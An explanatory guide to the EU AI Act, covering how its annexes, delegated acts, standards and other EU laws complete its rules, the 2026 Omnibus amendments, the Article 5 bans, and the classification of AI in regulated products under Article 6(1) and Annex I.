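# How the EU AI Act relies on other legislation and on annexes the Commission can amend

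## The AI Act, its annexes and the kinds of EU rule that complete it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has articles numbered 1 to 113, followed by fourteen annexes. It bans some uses of AI, sets conditions on others that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and places almost no requirements on most AI systems. It applies to a company outside the EU if the company sells an AI system in the EU or if people in the EU use what its system produces. It does not cover systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or systems that exist only for scientific research.

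The AI Act's articles alone do not show what a given system must satisfy. Whether the AI in a lift or a medical device is high-risk depends on product laws listed in Annex I. For a recruitment tool, it depends on Annex III, a list of uses. The technical detail of the requirements is left to standards outside the Act. Some of this material can change without a new law, because the European Commission, the Union's executive, can amend several annexes, including Annex III. Annex I, however, changes only when the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers sit, pass legislation. They did so in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or AI Omnibus, the first law to amend the AI Act.

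### Risk levels, roles and the two routes into the high-risk class

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Commission counts nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs or scores exams, may go on the market only if they meet a set of requirements. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency duties, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. The rest are minimal-risk, and the Act places almost no requirements on them. *Regulation 2024/1689/EU* (2024), a summary by the EU's workplace-safety agency, EU-OSHA, gives spam filters and video games as examples. "Limited" and "minimal" are shorthand, whereas "high-risk" is a legal class with its own classification rules. The levels can overlap. For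 example, a high-risk recruitment tool that chats with applicants must also meet the chatbot disclosure requirement. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs, are covered in a separate chapter based on what a model can do, as the European Parliament's research service explains in *AI Act* (2025).

Duties under the Act depend on a party's role as well as the system's risk. Article 3 defines the roles, and the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces it with the 2026 changes marked up in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than in a personal, non-professional activity. A firm that develops and sells a CV-screening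 tool is therefore its provider, and an employer that uses the tool to screen applications is a deployer. An employer that builds such a tool for its own use is both. Importers, distributors and product manufacturers also have duties, but providers have the heaviest ones for high-risk systems.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), a system must meet two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, meaning a part that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment of the product, which is a check by an outside body. The Commission's overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. Under Article 6(2), a stand-alone system is high-risk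 if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas such as employment and education. A provider can still show that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people.

### The product-safety model

The AI Act takes its whole method for high-risk systems, including the term "conformity assessment", from EU product law. The EU has long regulated goods such as toys, lifts and radio equipment on a common pattern, called the New Legislative Framework since 2008. The law sets essential requirements, which are the results a product must achieve, and leaves the technical details to standards. The manufacturer then carries out a conformity assessment to show that the product meets the requirements. Depending on the product, the manufacturer may do this alone or may need a notified body, an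 independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. If the product passes, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. National market surveillance authorities can check the product afterwards and order it off the market.

The AI Act's essential requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They are broad and leave out much of the technical detail. For example, *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, summarises risk management as a continuous process throughout a system's lifecycle, with regular review and updating. This doesn't specify which tests a provider must run or what result is good enough. Harmonised standards are meant to supply these details.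 A provider that follows one benefits from a presumption of conformity, so an authority that thinks the system falls short has to show why. A provider may meet the requirements another way, but must then demonstrate compliance itself.

In rough order, the maker of the CV-screening tool sets up risk management, checks its training data, writes the technical documentation, and assesses its own system against Articles 8 to 15. It then signs the declaration, affixes the CE marking (in digital form, for software) and registers the system in an EU database. The maker does not need to involve an outside body, but makers of certain biometric systems may have to. AI in a regulated product follows the assessment procedure in the law covering that product.

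The AI Act protects fundamental rights with the tools of product law, which were developed for physical hazards and don't fit this purpose perfectly. It is much harder to write a standard for whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly than for whether a lift cable holds a given load. The standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's research service, the first one for the AI Act, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

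### What each kind of text can do

The Act's references lead to several kinds of document, which differ in legal force. The table draws on the European Commission's *Types of EU law* and on EUR-Lex's summary of the Treaty articles on legal acts, *The European Union's secondary law*. EUR-Lex is the EU's legal database.

| Kind of text | Who adopts it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Normally Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Yes, in full and directly in every member state |
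| Directive | Normally Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Yes, on member states, which must achieve its result through national law |
| National law | The member state's parliament or government | Yes, within that state |
| Annex | The institutions that adopt the act it belongs to; the Commission can later amend some | Yes, as part of that act |
| Delegated act | The Commission, under a power in the law concerned and subject to objection by Parliament or Council | Yes |
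| Implementing act | The Commission, under the eye of a committee of member-state representatives; exceptionally the Council | Yes |
| Harmonised standard | European standardisation organisations, at the Commission's request | No, but once the Official Journal carries its reference, following it gives a presumption of conformity |
| Guidelines | The Commission | No; they give its reading of the law |

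The difference between a regulation and a directive matters in practice because Annex I lists both. The rules on medical devices are a regulation, so the same text binds manufacturers in every member state. Radio equipment and pressure equipment come under directives, so the manufacturer's duties are in the national laws that implement them, and the reader needs those laws as well. National law also applies where the AI Act leaves something to the member states, as it does with much of the penalty system.

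The Commission adopts both delegated and implementing acts. A delegated act can change or add to the law, but only in its non-essential elements. The Commission would use one to amend Annex III. An implementing act sets uniform rules for applying the law without changing its text. For example, the Commission must use one to specify how national authorities run regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments where firms can try out new AI systems.

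Standards and guidelines have more influence than the "no" in the table suggests. A provider can lawfully disregard both, but few will want to justify their approach from scratch to an authority that consults the Commission's guidelines. The Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on what the Act means, and it may disagree with the Commission.

A non-binding text can also gain legal force through a binding one. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, the drafting manual that Parliament, Council and Commission share, warns that citing such a text is not enough to make it binding, and that drafters must make clear they intend it to be compulsory. Article 3 of the AI Act, for example, uses the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise from a 2003 Commission recommendation. The recommendation is not binding in itself, but a firm must meet its definition to receive the Act's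 concessions for small companies.

Unless the text indicates otherwise, references from one EU law to another are what the Joint Practical Guide calls dynamic. They point to the other law as amended, or to its successor if a new law has replaced it. If Parliament and Council amend the Pressure Equipment Directive, the entry in Annex I will refer to the amended directive, and a provider's obligations under the AI Act may change without any amendment to the AI Act itself. The drawback, according to the guide, is that the content of the referring provision is "not predetermined". The guide also advises drafters to write acts that people can understand without consulting other acts, and to avoid references that lead to a further reference. The AI Act does poorly on both counts, because Article 6(1) refers to Annex I, Annex I to a product law, and the product law to its own rules on conformity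 assessment.

### What the fourteen annexes contain

Drafters put long or technical material in an annex, and the manual gives lists of products, forms and tables of figures as typical cases. An annex is an integral part of its act and is as binding as the articles, but it should not create any right or obligation that the articles lack. Annex III therefore has legal effect only because Article 6(2) classifies the systems in it as high-risk, and other articles set out the duties that follow. Keeping a list apart from the articles is also politically useful, because Parliament and Council can decide the policy and leave later updates of the detail to the Commission, without reopening the whole law.

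EU-OSHA gives the titles of the first thirteen annexes, and the AI Omnibus added the fourteenth. In plain terms they contain the following:

- **Annex I:** EU product laws that can make AI high-risk, in two parts, Section A and Section B.
- **Annex II:** criminal offences for which police may, exceptionally, use live biometric identification in public places to find a suspect.
- **Annex III:** high-risk uses of AI, in eight areas.
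- **Annex IV:** what the technical documentation of a high-risk system must include.
- **Annex V:** what the EU declaration of conformity must include.
- **Annex VI:** the conformity assessment that a provider carries out itself.
- **Annex VII:** the conformity assessment that involves a notified body.
- **Annex VIII:** the information to enter in the EU database on registration.
- **Annex IX:** the information to register before testing an Annex III system in real-world conditions.
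- **Annex X:** EU laws on large-scale IT systems for borders, migration and justice.
- **Annex XI:** the technical documentation for general-purpose AI models.
- **Annex XII:** what the provider of such a model must tell companies that build on it.
- **Annex XIII:** criteria for designating a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk.
- **Annex XIV:** codes for the types of AI system that a notified body is competent to assess.

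A provider needs only Annexes I and III to determine whether its system is high-risk. Annexes IV to VIII matter mostly once a system is known to be high-risk.

### The AI Omnibus

By late 2025 preparations for the high-risk rules were well behind schedule. Standards were not ready, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act relies on. According to the recitals of the AI Omnibus (the numbered reasons at its head), both delays contributed to a compliance burden "heavier than expected". On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a wider package to simplify EU digital law.

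Parliament adopted its amendments to the proposal on 26 March 2026, under the title *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed the compromise text on 13 May, as the Council of the EU recorded in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication instead of the usual twenty, because most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August.

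The Omnibus also amends two sectoral acts, the regulations on civil aviation and on machinery. Once it enters into force, its changes become part of the laws it amends, so a reader looking for current obligations can consult those laws instead. The reasons for the 2026 changes, however, appear only in the Omnibus's recitals, because drafters do not rewrite the recitals of an older act. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy has footnotes that point to the relevant recitals. Some copies of the AI Act are outdated, including the European Commission's page for Article 6, which has the earlier wording without paragraphs 1a to 1c. The text with legal force is the one in the Official Journal.

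## Checking for a prohibited practice: which other laws complete Article 5

Article 5 comes first in any check because no documentation, testing or CE marking can make a prohibited practice lawful. The article also applies more widely than most of the Act. It covers free and open-source software, which is exempt from many of the Act's other rules, and the grace period for high-risk systems already on the market does not apply to its bans.

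Article 5(1) now contains ten prohibitions. The Commission's overview lists nine, presumably because it combines the two newest, points (ba) and (bb). The table is based on Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text and shows which other law each point depends on.

| Point | What it bans | Outside law needed to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | None |
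| (b) | Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same kind of harm | None |
| (ba) | Generating realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without consent | Data protection law, for how to collect and prove consent |
| (bb) | Generating child sexual abuse material | Directive 2011/93/EU for the definitions; national law for the exception |
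| (c) | Social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context | None |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Data protection law, for the meaning of "profiling" |
| (e) | Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images | None |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | None |
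| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits | Mainly data protection law, for whether a dataset is "lawfully acquired" and so exempt from the ban when someone labels or filters it |
| (h) | Police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places | Annex II, national criminal law and a national law permitting the use |

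The eight older bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the two new ones since 2 December 2026. Some online copies of Article 5, like some of Article 6, are outdated. For example, the page on the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu lacks points (ba) and (bb).

The bans also rest on two articles of the EU treaties, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices*. Most rest on the internal market article, which is also the basis for product law. The bans on live biometric identification, biometric categorisation and individual crime prediction rest on the data protection article so far as they concern law enforcement. Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from EU police and justice law, so the law enforcement parts of these bans do not bind Denmark, and they bind Ireland only where it has joined the underlying rules on police cooperation.

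### Police use of live facial recognition

Point (h) has the longest chain of references. It covers real-time remote biometric identification, which means comparing people's faces or other physical or behavioural features with a database, without their active involvement and without significant delay. This is usually live facial recognition. The point bans only the use of such a system, so a company may still sell one. The ban applies only to use for law enforcement in places open to the public, including privately owned ones such as shopping centres. A supermarket that scans its customers for its own purposes is instead subject to Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which forbids processing biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies.

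Police may use the technology only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing persons and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. The third, which is the only one that depends on Annex II, is to locate or identify a person suspected of certain serious offences.

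The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex II* has sixteen entries:

- terrorism, sabotage and the unlawful seizure of aircraft or ships;
- murder, grievous bodily injury, rape, kidnapping and hostage-taking;
- trafficking in human beings, and the sexual exploitation of children;
- trafficking in drugs, weapons, human organs or nuclear material;
- organised or armed robbery, and environmental crime;
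- crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court;
- participation in a criminal organisation involved in any of these.

Fraud, burglary and ordinary theft are missing, so police cannot use live facial recognition to find a burglar, however long the possible sentence.

An offence comes within the exception only if it is listed in Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years' custody in the member state concerned, whatever sentence the suspect is likely to get. National law also defines the offences, according to the recital behind this rule, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. "Sabotage" or "environmental crime" may therefore cover different conduct in different states, and the same act could justify live facial recognition in one country but not in its neighbour. If a state raised its maximum for an environmental offence from three years to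 five, the offence would come within the exception without any change to the AI Act.

Even then, police may not use the technology unless their member state has passed a law that allows it. Under Article 5(5), each state may permit all, some or none of the uses that point (h) allows. A state that permits any must specify the purposes and the Annex II offences for which police may use the technology, how they apply for authorisation and who supervises them. It must send these rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them. It may also restrict remote biometric identification more tightly than the Act does.

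Suppose police want to scan faces at a railway station to find a man suspected of armed robbery. Armed robbery is in Annex II, so they check the maximum sentence in the national criminal code, and then check whether the national law on biometric identification covers this offence. If it does, they must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, register the system in the EU database and obtain authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. Whichever body authorises the scan must limit it to the time, area and people strictly necessary. Police may then use the system only to confirm the identity of the man they are seeking.

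In an urgent case, police can start scanning before they have authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. A match alone can never justify a decision with an adverse legal effect on the person. Police must also notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use, and both authorities report to the Commission every year.

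### The bans on intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material

The two new bans respond to generative AI, especially "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude ones. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person engaged in sexually explicit activity. The ban applies unless the person's consent is freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. The person must consent to the generation or manipulation itself, so agreeing to pose for a photograph is not enough.

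The Omnibus recitals narrow the ban further. "Realistic" refers to how credibly the material depicts the person's face, voice or body, so an absurd background does not take an image outside the ban. The ban does not cover depictions of cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, people nobody could identify, or partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts. Article 5(1b) adds an exception for edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the nature of the sexual activity shown, so adjusting the contrast of an existing nude photograph does not count as "manipulating" it. This exception applies only to point (ba), and there is no equivalent for material depicting children.

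Point (bb) defines what it bans only by reference to "material or performance" within the meaning of Article 2(c) and (e) of Directive 2011/93/EU, the EU's criminal law directive on child sexual abuse. Article 2(c) covers visual depictions of a child, meaning anyone under 18, in real or simulated sexually explicit conduct, and depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. It also covers depictions of people who appear to be children, and realistic images. Article 2(e) covers live performances, including online ones. Point (bb) can therefore cover wholly synthetic material and, unlike point (ba), does not require an identifiable victim. Because the AI Act is a regulation, the definitions it borrows from the directive now apply directly to companies as well.

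The definitions are the same across the EU, but the exception depends on national law, because point (bb) does not apply where national law provides a "without right" defence. The phrase comes from Article 5(1) of the directive, which requires states to punish the listed conduct only when it is committed without right, and so leaves room for legitimate activity. The EU's recitals give the examples of authorities that generate such material to investigate crime and testers who probe an AI system to check whether it complies with the ban.

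The second example carries a legal risk for testers, because a recital can guide interpretation but cannot create a defence that national law lacks. A company that tests its image generator in three member states needs to check the criminal law of all three, because the same test may be lawful in only two of them.

The directive is about to change. In June 2026 negotiators agreed on a recast, a new directive to replace the old text. According to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026), the recast criminalises new technological offences and extends the time limits for prosecution. By late 2026 it was still not law. The EPP Group, the largest political group in Parliament, wrote in *Justice for child sexual abuse victims must not expire* that the Civil Liberties Committee was about to endorse the deal and that the EU was "set to adopt" it. For now, point (bb) refers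 to the 2011 definitions.

A recast normally repeals the old directive and provides that references to it count as references to the new one, with a table matching the old article numbers to the new. The drafting rule on dynamic references leads to the same result. Once the repeal takes effect, point (bb) should therefore take its meaning from the new directive. If the new definitions are wider, the AI Act's ban will widen too. Most providers have never had reason to read this criminal law directive, but they will have to notice the change.

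### Separate tests for providers and deployers

Article 5(1a) limits both new bans because almost any capable image generator could produce prohibited material if someone tried hard enough, and a ban on every system with that ability would have covered most of the market. It sets one test for those who supply a system and another for those who use it.

A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations. One is that the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose. Article 3 determines intended purpose partly from advertising and sales material, so an app that markets itself as a way to undress people in photographs cannot escape through a disclaimer in its terms of use. The other situation concerns general tools, and it has two parts, both of which must be present:

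- The system's design, training, capabilities or interface make the prohibited output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that output, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or learns of from others.

The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This standard is softer than "reliably prevent" in the article, which is the binding text. How much failure the law allows will probably remain uncertain until an authority or court decides a case. What counts as reasonable also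 depends on how the provider releases the system. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor misuse and block users, but a developer who has published a model for download has far less control over it.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to generate or manipulate the prohibited material, whether the system has poor safeguards or the deployer has got round good ones. An advertising agency that makes product photographs with a badly protected image generator does not breach Article 5, even if the provider does, or if the generator produces a prohibited image by accident. If the agency gets round a well-protected generator's safeguards to produce a nude image of a real model without her consent, the agency is in breach, but the provider probably is not, as long as it corrects the weakness once it knows of it.

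Private users fall outside this test because they are not deployers. If a teenager makes nude deepfakes of classmates at home, Article 5 affects the teenager only indirectly, by keeping the tool off the market. The teenager's conduct is left to criminal law and to national rules on privacy and image rights.

### Practices that other laws ban

A system that Article 5 does not prohibit may still be illegal. Article 5(8) leaves in place the prohibitions that apply where an AI practice infringes other EU law. Data protection, consumer and equality law all contain such prohibitions, as does national criminal law that implements EU directives.

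An online shop might use AI to learn which pop-ups and countdown timers will push each visitor into a subscription. Point (a) of Article 5 bans manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, and an unwanted charge of a few euros a month may fall short of that. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling, has no such threshold and may still ban the practice. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) mentions this directive and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, as laws that may apply to manipulative design whether or not it uses AI.

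The overlap can also lead to two penalties for the same conduct. A company that supplies a tool for making child sexual abuse material may face both a fine under the AI Act and criminal prosecution. The Omnibus leaves both possible. However, member states must respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same offence if the AI Act penalty is criminal in nature.

Several authorities may have jurisdiction over the same case. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes responsibility for the bans as highly scattered, with different authorities in charge of different prohibitions even within one country. A year after the first bans began to apply, the think tank knew of no enforcement action. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 discuss how several of the bans overlap with other laws, but they predate points (ba) and (bb).

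### Why only legislators can change Article 5

The Commission cannot add, remove or reword a ban by delegated act. Article 97 of the AI Act lists every provision that gives it the power to adopt delegated acts, and Article 5 is not among them. The Commission has no power to amend Annex II either, so adding burglary to that annex's list of offences would also take a new law. The Commission reviews the bans every year and, if it finds a gap, considers proposing legislation.

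The Act sets criteria for changing Annex III but none for adding prohibitions, so the European Commission inferred its own from the purpose of Article 5. It requires at least two conditions. First, a new or emerging AI practice that Article 5 does not cover must undermine EU values or fundamental rights. Second, other EU legislation must leave a gap. One member state suggested banning AI for developing malware, but this failed the second condition because the Commission considered existing EU law on cybersecurity and attacks on information systems sufficient. Parliament and the Council can still ban a practice that does not meet the Commission's criteria.

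In its report of 20 May 2026, the first of these reviews, the Commission identified a potential gap for AI that generates child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate content. It had considered whether points (a) and (b) already covered such systems, but they did not, because both concern manipulating or exploiting people into harmful behaviour, and a nudification app does not influence the person in the picture. Criminal law already covered much of this material, but prosecuting someone who makes an image does not by itself take the app off the market. The Commission recognises in its approach that other laws may address a problem differently and leave part of it unaddressed.

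By then the legislators had agreed to fill the gap as part of their 7 May deal on the Omnibus. A footnote in the report still describes the Omnibus as under negotiation, so the Commission had probably finished most of the text before the deal. The member states had also changed their position since May 2025, when the Commission consulted them and most of those present saw no need to amend Article 5, mainly because the bans had applied for only a few months.

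There are good reasons to leave bans to legislators. A ban, unlike a high-risk classification, leaves a company no lawful way to sell its product. The Omnibus's recitals accept that the new bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and defend them as narrow and proportionate. A ban is also probably not the kind of non-essential element that a delegated act can change. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled a Council decision on border surveillance at sea, partly because rules that seriously interfere with fundamental rights need the legislature's involvement. The provider test in Article 5(1a) involves a political choice about how much prevention to demand from the maker of a general image generator or from an open-source developer. Elected politicians should answer for that choice because it affects a whole industry.

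The drawback is delay. The incidents in which the Commission found the gap date from January 2024 to May 2025, and the bans began to apply eighteen months after that period ended. Even this was quick by EU standards, because Parliament and the Council could add the bans to a bill that the Commission had already proposed for other reasons and that they were in a hurry to pass before August. Without that bill, the Commission would have had to draft a separate proposal after its report, and negotiations would have started only then. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. A short amendment should take much less time, but probably still more than a new kind of app needs to reach millions of users.

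## Classifying AI in regulated products: Article 6(1) and Annex I

An AI system that Article 5 does not ban may still be high-risk. For AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the classification rule is Article 6(1), which applies from 2 August 2028. It comes down to two questions, in this order:

1. Is the AI system a safety component of a product covered by an act in Annex I, or is it such a product itself?
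2. Does that act require the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment?

The system is high-risk only if both answers are yes. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), consumer goods can be high-risk as well as professional equipment. The guidelines also treat AI the same way whether it comes inside the product or separately, for instance as a software update, an add-on or a remote service.

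### The acts in Annex I

The table lists every act in Annex I after the 2026 changes, with a familiar product for each. Section A now starts at point 2 because the AI Omnibus deleted point 1, on machinery, and added machinery to the end of Section B.

| Entry | Act | Everyday product |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | Toy Safety Directive 2009/48/EC | Talking doll |
| A3 | Recreational Craft Directive 2013/53/EU | Motorboat |
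| A4 | Lifts Directive 2014/33/EU | Lift in a block of flats |
| A5 | Directive 2014/34/EU on equipment for explosive atmospheres (ATEX) | Petrol pump |
| A6 | Radio Equipment Directive 2014/53/EU | Wi-Fi thermostat |
| A7 | Pressure Equipment Directive 2014/68/EU | Pressure cooker |
| A8 | Regulation (EU) 2016/424 on cableway installations | Ski lift |
| A9 | Regulation (EU) 2016/425 on personal protective equipment | Bicycle helmet |
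| A10 | Regulation (EU) 2016/426 on appliances burning gaseous fuels | Gas boiler |
| A11 | Medical Devices Regulation (EU) 2017/745 | Hearing aid |
| A12 | Regulation (EU) 2017/746 on in vitro diagnostic medical devices | Pregnancy test |
| B13 | Regulation (EC) No 300/2008 on civil aviation security | Airport baggage scanner |
| B14 | Regulation (EU) No 168/2013 on two- and three-wheel vehicles and quadricycles | Motorcycle |
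| B15 | Regulation (EU) No 167/2013 on agricultural and forestry vehicles | Tractor |
| B16 | Marine Equipment Directive 2014/90/EU | Ship's life raft |
| B17 | Directive (EU) 2016/797 on rail interoperability | Passenger train |
| B18 | Regulation (EU) 2018/858 on the approval of motor vehicles | Car |
| B19 | Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 on the general safety of motor vehicles | Emergency braking in a new car |
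| B20 | Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 on civil aviation, only for unmanned aircraft and their parts | Drone |
| B21 | Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Robot lawnmower |

Article 6(1) applies in the same way to both sections of Annex I. The section that lists the sectoral act then determines whether the high-risk requirements apply directly or through that act.

Annex I lists laws rather than products, so a provider has to check whether its product falls under a listed law. The list is exhaustive and does not include the EU's general law on the safety of low-voltage electrical goods, so an AI-controlled toaster with no wireless connection is outside Annex I. If the manufacturer adds Wi-Fi, the toaster becomes radio equipment and comes under entry A6. Some products, such as a gas boiler with a wireless connection, fall under several entries, and the provider has to check each one.

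### What counts as a safety component

Some AI systems are themselves products. Diagnostic software sold on its own, for example, is a medical device, so its provider does not need to apply the definition of a safety component. For AI built into a lift or a boiler, that definition usually determines whether the system meets the first condition of Article 6(1).

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The AI Omnibus kept both criteria and specified that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. The provider sets this purpose in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A camera system that stops a factory robot when a person comes too close has a safety function, and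 so does software that shuts down equipment when it detects gas.

The provider has much less control over the alternative based on failure, which depends on how the product behaves when the AI goes wrong. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if a fault in it could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. Software that only plans the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result of a fault is a cold house or a high bill. Failure includes missed detections, false alarms, late outputs and performance that drifts over time, but the danger has to be more than theoretical.

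Some sectoral acts, including those on lifts and machinery, have their own definitions or lists of safety components. The Commission considers these irrelevant to Article 6(1). A manufacturer that has already identified its safety components under the Lifts Directive therefore still has to check its AI against the AI Act's definition.

### Convenience functions and dangerous failures

Recital 7 of the AI Omnibus states that the old definition of "safety component" risked making more systems high-risk than the danger justified. The Omnibus therefore adds two paragraphs to Article 6. Under paragraph 1a, an AI system is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under paragraph 1b, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component.

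The two paragraphs have opposite effects, and paragraph 1b prevails. Together they exclude very little that the old definition covered, since a system that has no safety purpose and whose failure poses no danger was never a safety component. Providers mostly gain certainty, because they can point to paragraph 1a when a customer or an authority assumes that any AI in a regulated product must be high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing is more optimistic and sees "welcome scope" for makers of medical devices to exclude purely ancillary AI features.

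A provider cannot show that a feature is not a safety component just by describing it as a convenience. It also has to work out what happens when the feature fails. In a lift, AI that decides which car to send to which floor is probably not a safety component, because a mistake only makes people wait. AI that times the closing of the doors is one, even if the provider designed it purely to move people faster, because a mistake could injure someone. The Commission treats lane assistance in cars the same way, because it can steer the car into a collision even if the driver sees it as a comfort feature.

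Two details of the wording are likely to cause arguments. Paragraph 1b covers systems whose failure "would" endanger health and safety, whereas the draft guidelines use "could", a lower bar. Paragraph 1b also omits the words "of persons or property", which appear in the definition. For example, a fault in the AI that optimises a washing machine could flood the kitchen without putting anyone at risk. The definition includes danger to property, but it is unclear whether paragraph 1b does, and so whether paragraph 1a excludes the system. The answer makes no difference for most household appliances, because they need no third-party assessment.

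### When the sectoral act requires an outside assessment

The sectoral act determines whether a product needs outside assessment, and the acts differ widely. A notified body must assess every new lift, so any AI safety component in a lift is high-risk. Protective equipment has three categories, and only the lowest, which includes ordinary sunglasses, needs no outside assessment. Medical devices have four classes. For cars, the outside assessment is type-approval by a national authority.

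Article 6(1) asks whether the product as a whole must undergo third-party conformity assessment. Even a simple AI component meets this condition if the product it is added to requires such an assessment. If the manufacturer can always certify the product itself, an AI system in that product is not high-risk under Article 6(1), even if it has an important safety function.

Under paragraph 1c of Article 6, also new in 2026, an outside assessment does not count toward the outside-assessment condition if the product needs it solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. The paragraph gives the distribution of radio spectrum and electromagnetic interference as examples. Without this exception, a smart speaker could have met the condition merely because its transmitter might disturb other devices.

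The exception matters most for radio equipment, which includes almost everything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. According to the European Commission, the Radio Equipment Directive never requires a manufacturer to use a notified body for the basic safety of a device. It may require one for spectrum use and for some additional requirements, such as protecting personal data. Since assessments on those grounds no longer count under paragraph 1c, entry A6 will rarely make a system high-risk by itself.

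The Commission had reached a similar result in its draft by interpreting the term "safety component" to exclude spectrum risks. Paragraph 1c is broader because it also covers AI that is itself the product and disregards all risks except those to health and safety, whereas the Commission's interpretation still counted risks to fundamental rights. For example, a baby monitor that needs a notified body only because of the rules on personal data appears to benefit from paragraph 1c, although privacy is a fundamental right.

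### Example: software that flags suspected tumours

A company develops AI software that marks suspected tumours on CT scans for a radiologist to review, and sells it to hospitals as a separate program. Is the software high-risk?

The company starts with Annex I, which lists the Medical Devices Regulation as entry A11. Under that regulation, software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis is a medical device. The company's software is therefore a product covered by a listed act, so the answer to the first question is yes, whether or not the software is also a safety component.

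Next, the company looks up the device's class. Medical devices fall into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk, and Annex VIII of the Medical Devices Regulation contains the rules for sorting them. Rule 11, which covers software, currently puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa by default. The software is in class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, quotes the text in its guide to the rule.

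A missed tumour can be fatal, which points to class III. The company might argue for a lower class because a radiologist reads every scan and the software only informs that reading. The class matters under device law, since a higher class brings closer scrutiny. It makes no difference under the AI Act, because classes IIa, IIb and III all require a notified body. The answer to the second question is yes, and the software is high-risk. From 2 August 2028 it must meet the AI Act's requirements as well as those of the Medical Devices Regulation.

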